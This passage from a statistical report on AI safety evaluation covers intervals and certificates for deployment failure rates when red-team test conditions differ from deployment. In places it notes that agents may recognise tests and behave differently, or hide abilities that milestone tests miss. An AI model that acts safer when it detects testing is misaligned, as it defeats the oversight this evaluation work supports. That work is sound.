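Both results describe only the distribution that the trials came from. In an environment without a payment tool, the probability of an unauthorised payment is zero, so the 7.7% bound is correct but gives no information about what the agent would do with access to a bank account. More trials in the same environment would lower the bound without making it more relevant. If the environment included a mock payment tool, the sixth mode would be identified, and 60 clean trials would limit its rate in the new test to about 5%.

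## Check coverage and compare the alternatives

The bounds on unseen failure modes are guaranteed to hold in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, whatever the true rates in the test environment. The penalised interval for the deployment failure rate has no such guarantee, because its coverage, which is how often it contains the true rate, depends on the size of the real gap. An evaluator can calculate the coverage for any gap before running the trials.

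### Coverage at a given gap

Suppose the real gap is θ₀, so that ln τ = ln q + θ₀. The evaluator observes a flagged share q̂ and reports an interval from ln q̂ − h to ln q̂ + h, where h is the half-width on the log scale. The interval contains the true rate when

|(ln q̂ − ln q) − θ₀| ≤ h

The term in brackets is the sampling error, which is approximately normal with mean zero and standard error se. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

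coverage = Φ((h − θ₀)/se) − Φ((−h − θ₀)/se)

For 2 flags in 300 trials, se is 0.71, and h is 1.39 under the sharp assumption and 2.12 with the fivefold ridge penalty. If the real gap is fivefold, θ₀ is 1.61. The second term is then negligible for both intervals, so coverage is Φ(−0.32), or 38%, for the sharp interval and Φ(0.73), or 77%, for the penalised one.

| Real gap | 2 of 300: sharp | 2 of 300: penalised | 20 of 3,000: sharp | 20 of 3,000: penalised |
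|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.7% | 95% | about 100% |
| Twofold | 83% | 98% | 13% | about 100% |
| Fivefold | 38% | 77% | about 0% | 60% |
| Tenfold | 10% | 40% | about 0% | 0.2% |
| 21-fold | 1% | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |

The sharp interval reaches its nominal 95% coverage only if there is no gap. With a fivefold gap, running ten times as many trials lowers its coverage from 38% to almost zero, because a shorter interval around the wrong value is less likely to contain the right one.

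More trials also make the penalised interval less reliable when the gap is fivefold or larger. With unlimited trials, its coverage would be 100% for any gap below fivefold and zero for any gap above it. The 300-trial interval covers a tenfold gap 40% of the time only because sampling error widens it.

The normal approximation is rough when an evaluator expects only two flags. Coverage calculated from the exact probability of each possible count, with one-sided bounds for runs with no flags, depends on the direction of the gap. If failures are five times as common in deployment as flags are in testing, the sharp interval covers the true rate 14% of the time and the penalised one 87%. If they are a fifth as common, the figures are 41% and 68%. The penalty therefore helps more than the table suggests when testing understates the failure rate, which is the direction that matters for safety.

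### Correct on average over the prior

If the gap varies from one evaluation to the next according to the evaluator's own prior, with mean zero and variance σ², the total error, (ln q̂ − ln q) − θ₀, has variance se² + σ². The evaluator used this variance to set h, so the penalised interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average. It does so more often when the gap is small and less often when the gap is large.

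The sharp interval does not have this property. Its coverage, averaged over the same gaps, falls from 80% with 300 trials to 39% with 3,000 and 13% with 30,000.

In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, Gustafson and Greenland (2009) imagine a laboratory that studies a long series of different questions. They call the share of its intervals that contain the truth average labwise coverage. If the prior matches how the true values vary across those questions, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the truth 95% of the time, whether or not the data identify the parameter.

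A poor prior does limited harm when the parameter is identified. In one simulation, most exposures had almost no effect on disease and a few had large effects. Ordinary confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals with the correct prior both contained the true value 95% of the time, but the Bayesian intervals were about half as long. Seven incorrect priors gave coverage between 90% and 97%.

Their results for an unidentified parameter depend much more on the prior. They simulated a survey of 500 people in which some didn't answer, and the people who didn't answer might differ from those who did. The gap in this example is the difference in log odds between the two groups. The investigator believes that it lies between −2 and 2, which means at most a 7.4-fold difference in odds. The three methods assume no gap, treat −2 and 2 as hard limits, or use a uniform prior between them:

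| Where the real gaps lie | No gap assumed | Hard limits | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2, as believed | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| −1 to 3 | 40% | 95% | 84% |
| −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always exactly 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average length of interval | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The prior gives exactly the stated coverage when it matches the real gaps, but too little when the real gaps are wider than the investigator thought. The hard limits give better coverage in that case, but their intervals are longer. Assuming no gap gives the worst coverage in every row.

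A wrong prior does less harm when the data restrict the unknowns indirectly. In a simulated study of 500 cases and 500 controls with misreported exposures, ignoring the errors gave 44% coverage. Fixing sensitivity and specificity at 85% gave 81% coverage and produced no interval for 19% of the datasets. Four incorrect priors on the error rates gave between 87% and 95% coverage. The data helped because the share of people reporting exposure has to lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. The same restriction links a judge's error rates to the flagged rate, but nothing comparable restricts the whole gap θ.

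Gustafson and Greenland recommend that analysts start with one prior broad enough to include the range of informed opinion, then simulate coverage when reality differs from that prior. Their example is a study of 4,626 industrial sand workers exposed to silica dust, among whom 109 died of lung cancer when 68.1 deaths were expected. Nobody had recorded who smoked, so they used priors based on other smoking data, which moved the 95% interval for the relative risk from 1.31–1.91 to 1.12–1.73. When they shifted those priors' centres or doubled their variances in eight combinations, coverage stayed between 92.0% and 95.2%. A large drop would have been a reason to revise the model.

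The same check on the red-team example, still using the fivefold ridge prior, gives:

| How the real gaps vary (95% limits) | 300 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Within threefold | 98% | 99.6% |
| Within fivefold, as in the prior | 95% | 95% |
| Within tenfold | 88% | 83% |
| Within 21-fold | 79% | 70% |
| Within fivefold of a centre of 2 | 90% | 87% |

These losses are larger than in the silica study, where the smoking data limited how wrong the priors could be. They are also larger with 30,000 trials than with 300, because there is less sampling error to widen the interval. An evaluator who finds 21-fold limits plausible should put them in the prior from the start.

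### What the average means for one release

A developer releases one model at a time, so a reader may ask whether an average over many gaps applies to that one release. Gustafson and Greenland suggest treating the next study as a random draw from the population of possible future studies. For an AI model, someone has to define that population. The GPT-5.4 forecast errors, for instance, may not belong to the same population as the gaps of coding agents.

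The population may also change over time. If each generation of models recognises tests more easily than the last, past gaps will be smaller than future ones. Gustafson and Greenland make a similar point about combining a series of earlier studies to improve a prior. Combining the studies this way treats them as interchangeable, which may be wrong when they follow one another in time, so the analyst may have to model the trend.

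A more serious difficulty is that some errors do more harm than others. The case for labwise coverage applies when missing the truth does equal harm in every study, as it might in a screening project that tests thousands of genes. Suppose nine releases in ten have a twofold gap and the tenth has a 21-fold gap. The penalised interval from 300 trials would cover the true rate in 89% of releases, but more than four-fifths of the misses would be releases with the 21-fold gap. If those gaps run upwards, the interval fails mostly on models that are much more dangerous than they looked.

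For one release, the 95% guarantees nothing to a reader who rejects the prior, so it is only as credible as the argument for that prior. A reader who accepts the prior should be willing to bet at 19 to 1 that the interval contains the true rate.

A regulator who sees many releases is closer to the imagined laboratory and can test the claim. Suppose the regulator collects 20 intervals, each from about 300 trials, and later learns the deployment failure rates. Four or more intervals would miss the deployment rate only 1.6% of the time if the fivefold prior is right, but 64% of the time if the real limits are 21-fold. Twenty releases would thus have a reasonable chance of exposing a prior that is much too narrow, provided somebody measures the deployment rates accurately and the releases don't all share one cause of failure.

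### Hard limits

Fivefold hard limits treat every gap up to fivefold alike and extend the sharp interval by a factor of five at each end. For 2 flags in 300, this gives about 0.03% to 13%. If the gap is at most fivefold, coverage is at least 97.5% whichever value is true.

The interval can be somewhat shorter. When the gap is at its upper limit, sampling error can realistically make the interval miss the true value in only one direction, so 1.645 standard errors are enough, rather than 1.96. This gives an interval of 0.04% to 11%, with coverage of at least 95%. Gustafson and Greenland used this kind of interval in their survey example.

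Hard limits don't account for how plausible each value between them is, so the upper end is unlikely. Under the fivefold ridge prior, the probability of a deployment failure rate above 13% is about 0.3%. The limits also don't account for gaps beyond them. If the real gap is 21-fold, the wide interval's coverage is 47%.

Evaluators can also put limits on the judge's error rates, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Noisy but Valid*. Their method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold T. It estimates the judge's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f from a small calibration set, has the judge label a much larger set, and uses the observation model to convert T into a threshold on flags:

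f + (s − f)T

The method then lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error in both sets, and certifies the model if the observed share of flags is below the new threshold.

Uncertainty about s and f makes the test fail some safe models that it would otherwise certify. Feng and colleagues made this happen less often by moving any estimate outside a plausible range to the nearest edge of that range. The improvement was most noticeable with fewer than 50 human labels.

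They warn that if the true error rates lie outside the limits, the test may certify unsafe models more often than its nominal 5%. For example, suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and the judge raises no false alarms but catches only half the failures. An evaluator who is sure that good judges catch at least 80% would raise the estimate of s, the share of failures caught, from 50% to 80%. The threshold for the flag rate would then be 0.8% instead of the correct 0.5%. With enough trials, the test would certify every model with a failure rate below 1.6%. Their experiments don't measure how much more often unsafe models would be certified, because they centred the tight limits on the judge's true rates.

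In this example, the calibration data were inconsistent with the limit, but the method enforced it anyway. A penalty centred on 80% would have less influence on the estimate as human labels accumulated. This is the main argument for a penalty over a hard limit, but it applies only when there are some data.

Even correct limits don't protect against an unlucky calibration set. Feng and colleagues describe a text classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% allowed. They used 25 labelled examples to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate at 53%, which raised the threshold on flags to 67%. The judge flagged only 45%, so the test certified the classifier. They also caution that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, which is where a safety evaluator would most want to use them.

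### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

A full prior requires more detailed beliefs than most people have. Someone may be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some figure but have no opinion about the shape of the distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few partial beliefs like this, and uses the prior consistent with them that is least favourable to the claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. It takes four steps to calculate how many miles a driverless car must cover without a fatal accident before its maker can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

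1. The maker states two beliefs. Before road testing, it is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal g of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. It is also certain that no car can have fewer than one fatal accident in 10¹⁵ miles.
2. Infinitely many priors satisfy these statements. To find the worst, the method puts the whole 90% at g itself, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely.
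3. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate T. Among the rates that would make the claim false, this one makes a clean record most likely.
4. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs. If w is the prior confidence in the goal and n is the number of miles without a fatal accident, that confidence is

w(1 − g)^n / [w(1 − g)^n + (1 − w)(1 − T)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

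n = ln[19(1 − w)/w] / (T − g)

The car needs 69 million test miles with w = 90% and 476 million with w = 10%. The classical calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. The method is therefore conservative only relative to the maker's stated belief, and a more confident maker gets a shorter test.

It also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however many miles the car drives, because the stated beliefs allow a prior with no probability on rates below g.

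For the agent with no flags, suppose the evaluator was 50% sure beforehand that the flagged rate was at most 0.1%. After 300 clean trials, the formula gives 94% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. For the agent with two flags, suppose the evaluator was 90% sure beforehand that the rate was at most 0.1%, and certain that it was at least one in a million. The worst prior now puts the 90% at one in a million, where two flags would be almost impossible, and the remaining 10% just above 1%, where they would be far more likely. Confidence that the rate is at most 1% falls to about two in a million, although the observed rate is 0.67%. Once flags appear, the evaluator has to state more beliefs to get a usable answer.

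Zhao and colleagues count fatal accidents on public roads, so they have no gap between test and deployment to worry about, or at most a small one. For red-team trials, the evaluator would need to apply the same reasoning to θ. Take the single belief that the gap has a 95% probability of being within fivefold. The worst prior puts 95% at exactly a fivefold increase and 5% at a gap so large that it breaks any ceiling. The confidence in a ceiling T is then at most

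0.95 × P(q ≤ T/5)

This is always below 95%, so no number of clean trials lets the evaluator certify any ceiling with 95% confidence. With 300 clean trials and a uniform prior on q, the evaluator can be 90% confident in a ceiling of 4.9%.

If the evaluator is also 99.5% sure that the gap is within twentyfold, the worst prior puts 4.5% of its probability at twentyfold and only 0.5% beyond. The 95% ceiling then falls to about 5.9%, compared with 1.7% under the fivefold normal prior with the same trials. Most of the difference comes from the shape of the bell curve, which puts much of its probability on small gaps. The evaluator may never have meant to assert that small gaps are so likely.

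### Perhaps there is no gap at all

The opposite approach is to give the sharp assumption some probability of being exactly true and spread the rest over the alternatives. Gustafson (2020) studies such priors in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*. An evaluator could put 50% probability on θ = 0 and 50% on the fivefold ridge prior. For 2 flags in 300, the 95% interval is then 0.11% to 4.2%, which is between the sharp and penalised intervals in width.

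The trials can change the evaluator's 50% probability for the sharp assumption only through the Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds. The Bayes factor is the marginal likelihood with the assumption divided by the marginal likelihood without it. If the evaluator uses the same prior on q in both cases, the two marginal likelihoods are equal, as they were for every scale σ. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the probability stays at 50% however many trials are run.

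Gustafson shows that in other problems, some assumptions are fully testable, while for others the data shift the probability only part of the way, however large the sample. A survey of HIV infection had 787 participants, 36 of whom had missing test results. The convenient assumption is that infection is as common among those 36 as among the rest. Nobody can check this without their results, yet the Bayes factor was 3.73 in its favour, which would raise a 50% probability to 79%. With a different prior for the response rate and the infection rate under that assumption, the factor was 1.00, so the apparent evidence had come from the choice of prior.

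In the running example, a prior on the deployment failure rate creates the same kind of apparent evidence, as it did when tuning the scale. Two flags would raise the probability of no gap from 50% to 55% for someone who expected a rate of about 0.5%, give or take a factor of five, but lower it to 42% for someone who expected 0.1% with the same uncertainty.

Including the sharp assumption makes estimates worse when the assumption is wrong. In an example about misclassified outcomes, Gustafson compared estimates with and without a 50% probability that the measurements were perfect. Including that possibility cut the typical error by 25% when 50% was the right probability, but raised it by 45% when the measurements were never perfect. In another of his examples, including the assumption neither helps nor hurts the estimate if the alternative prior has its mean at the assumed value. The same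 is true of the running example on the log scale, because both halves of the mixture are centred on zero, so the best estimate of ln τ stays the same and only the interval gets shorter.

That shorter interval is hard to justify here because it depends on a 50% probability that the gap is exactly zero, which is a strong claim. A mixture makes more sense for a single component that could be exactly zero, such as the false-alarm rate after people have confirmed every flag.

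### Can an evaluator avoid the prior altogether?

Ritmeester (2026) argues in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* that a Bayesian often needs a prior only on the target. If this is true of the gap, there would be no need to choose a scale.

A 95% credible interval normally means that someone who has seen all the data should assign a 95% probability to the target being inside it. Ritmeester requires this only for someone who has seen the interval but not the rest of the data. The analyst may then choose one summary of the data and update on that alone. If the probability of each possible summary is known for every value of the target, the analyst needs only a prior on the target to apply Bayes' rule.

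In one of Ritmeester's examples, the analyst can estimate the proportion of cases that meet some criterion from the number that meet it, which has a binomial distribution. The calculation doesn't use other details of the cases, though they may matter to someone who studies them closely. This justifies an interval for the flagged rate q without a prior on, say, how failures depend on prompt length.

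It doesn't work for the deployment failure rate, because knowing τ doesn't determine the probability of two flags unless something restricts the gap. Ritmeester also allows bounds on the distribution instead of the distribution itself, but without limits on θ those bounds are too wide to be useful.

Another result in the same paper shows how much such limits matter. Any test of one hypothesis against another yields a Bayes factor, which is the probability of a positive result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. Here, a positive result is a run of 300 trials with no flags. The first hypothesis is that the deployment failure rate is at least 1%, and the second is that it is at most 0.01%.

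| Allowed gap | Highest probability of no flags if τ is at least 1% | Lowest probability of no flags if τ is at most 0.01% | Guaranteed Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 97% | 20 |
| Up to fivefold | 55% | 86% | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | about 100% | about 0% | about 0 |

With no gap, a clean run is strong evidence for the lower rate. With a gap of up to fivefold, it guarantees very little, and with an unlimited gap it guarantees nothing. Ritmeester's method removes the need for priors on details that the analyst can ignore, but the analyst can't ignore the gap because the definition of the target depends on it.

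### A certificate that states its assumptions

If no calculation can remove the assumption, a certificate can at least include it next to the result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) does this for dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in several steps. Testers often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it reaches it. The paper examines what a record with no successes implies for an agent that can make many attempts in deployment.

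The guarantee rests on the paper's "transport assumption", which is that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. In this report's terms, the assumption requires that no gap runs in the dangerous direction. According to the abstract, the audit does not test this assumption.

They then reanalyse a published evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case is a success probability of about 8.8% per milestone, which gives a probability of about 1 in 16,600 (0.088 to the fourth power) of passing all four in a row. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, the probability of completing the task in B attempts is at most (B − 3) times that figure. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169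 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the bound from the same forty failures stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts.

The transport assumption matters as much as the rule about failed attempts, because modest gaps at each step multiply into a large one over a long task. If each milestone were twice as likely to be completed in deployment as from the prepared state, the bound on completing all four in a row would grow sixteenfold, and the certificate would cover 13 attempts instead of 169.

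An average is not enough to satisfy the assumption either. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a hidden ability with probability r. With the ability, it passes every milestone, so its overall chance of passing two in a row is r, not r². They also cite earlier work in which milestone tests understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

A regulator reading the certificate can see exactly what to dispute, separately from the sampling error, even though the certificate measures the gap no better than an ordinary report does. An evaluator using a penalty can make this equally clear by printing the penalty's centre and scale beside the interval.

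### Choosing a method for the decision

On the log scale, the main options compare as follows for 2 flags in 300:

| Method | 95% interval for τ | Coverage: no gap | Coverage: fivefold gap | Coverage: 21-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp assumption | 0.17% to 2.7% | 95% | 38% | 1% |
| Half sharp, half ridge | 0.11% to 4.2% | 99% | 62% | 4% |
| Fivefold ridge penalty | 0.08% to 5.6% | 99.7% | 77% | 10% |
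| Fivefold hard limits | 0.03% to 13% | about 100% | 97.5% | 47% |

A penalty is the best choice for describing uncertainty, for example when forecasting incidents or deciding whether to pay for a better judge. Both tasks need probabilities across the whole range of rates, and hard limits give only the two ends. The evaluator should report the interval with its coverage under wider priors, so that readers can see how much the interval depends on the prior's scale.

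Certifying a ceiling calls for more caution. A regulator who wants a limit that holds for every gap up to fivefold should not accept an interval that misses a fivefold gap 23% of the time. Hard limits suit this purpose, and for the agent with no flags they give a ceiling of 5%, five times the ordinary bound. Adding up worst cases exaggerates the likely failure rate, but a certificate is meant to hold in the worst case it covers. Conservative Bayesian inference is an alternative when the developer can defend a few probabilities, such as a 99.5% chance that the gap is within twentyfold, but not a whole curve. In either case, the certificate should state the largest gap it allows, because its guarantee doesn't hold beyond that.

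Ranking two agents depends on the difference between their gaps. Suppose the judge flags 2 of 300 trials for one agent and 8 of 300 for another. If both agents have the same gap, it cancels, whether it is twofold or a hundredfold, and the second agent has a 96% probability of being worse in deployment. If the difference between the gaps is within twofold with 95% probability, that probability is 94%. If each agent has an independent fivefold gap, it drops to 84%, and even unlimited trials with the same flagged rates would raise it only to 88%.

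An evaluator who only needs a ranking can therefore leave the overall gap unpenalised and penalise only the difference between the two agents' gaps. A small scale for that difference is reasonable for two versions of one model that face the same prompts and the same judge, but much less so if one agent recognises tests far more often than the other. With the recognition rates and the response to recognition described earlier, that alone could make the gaps differ more than threefold, which would cancel most of the fourfold difference in flags.
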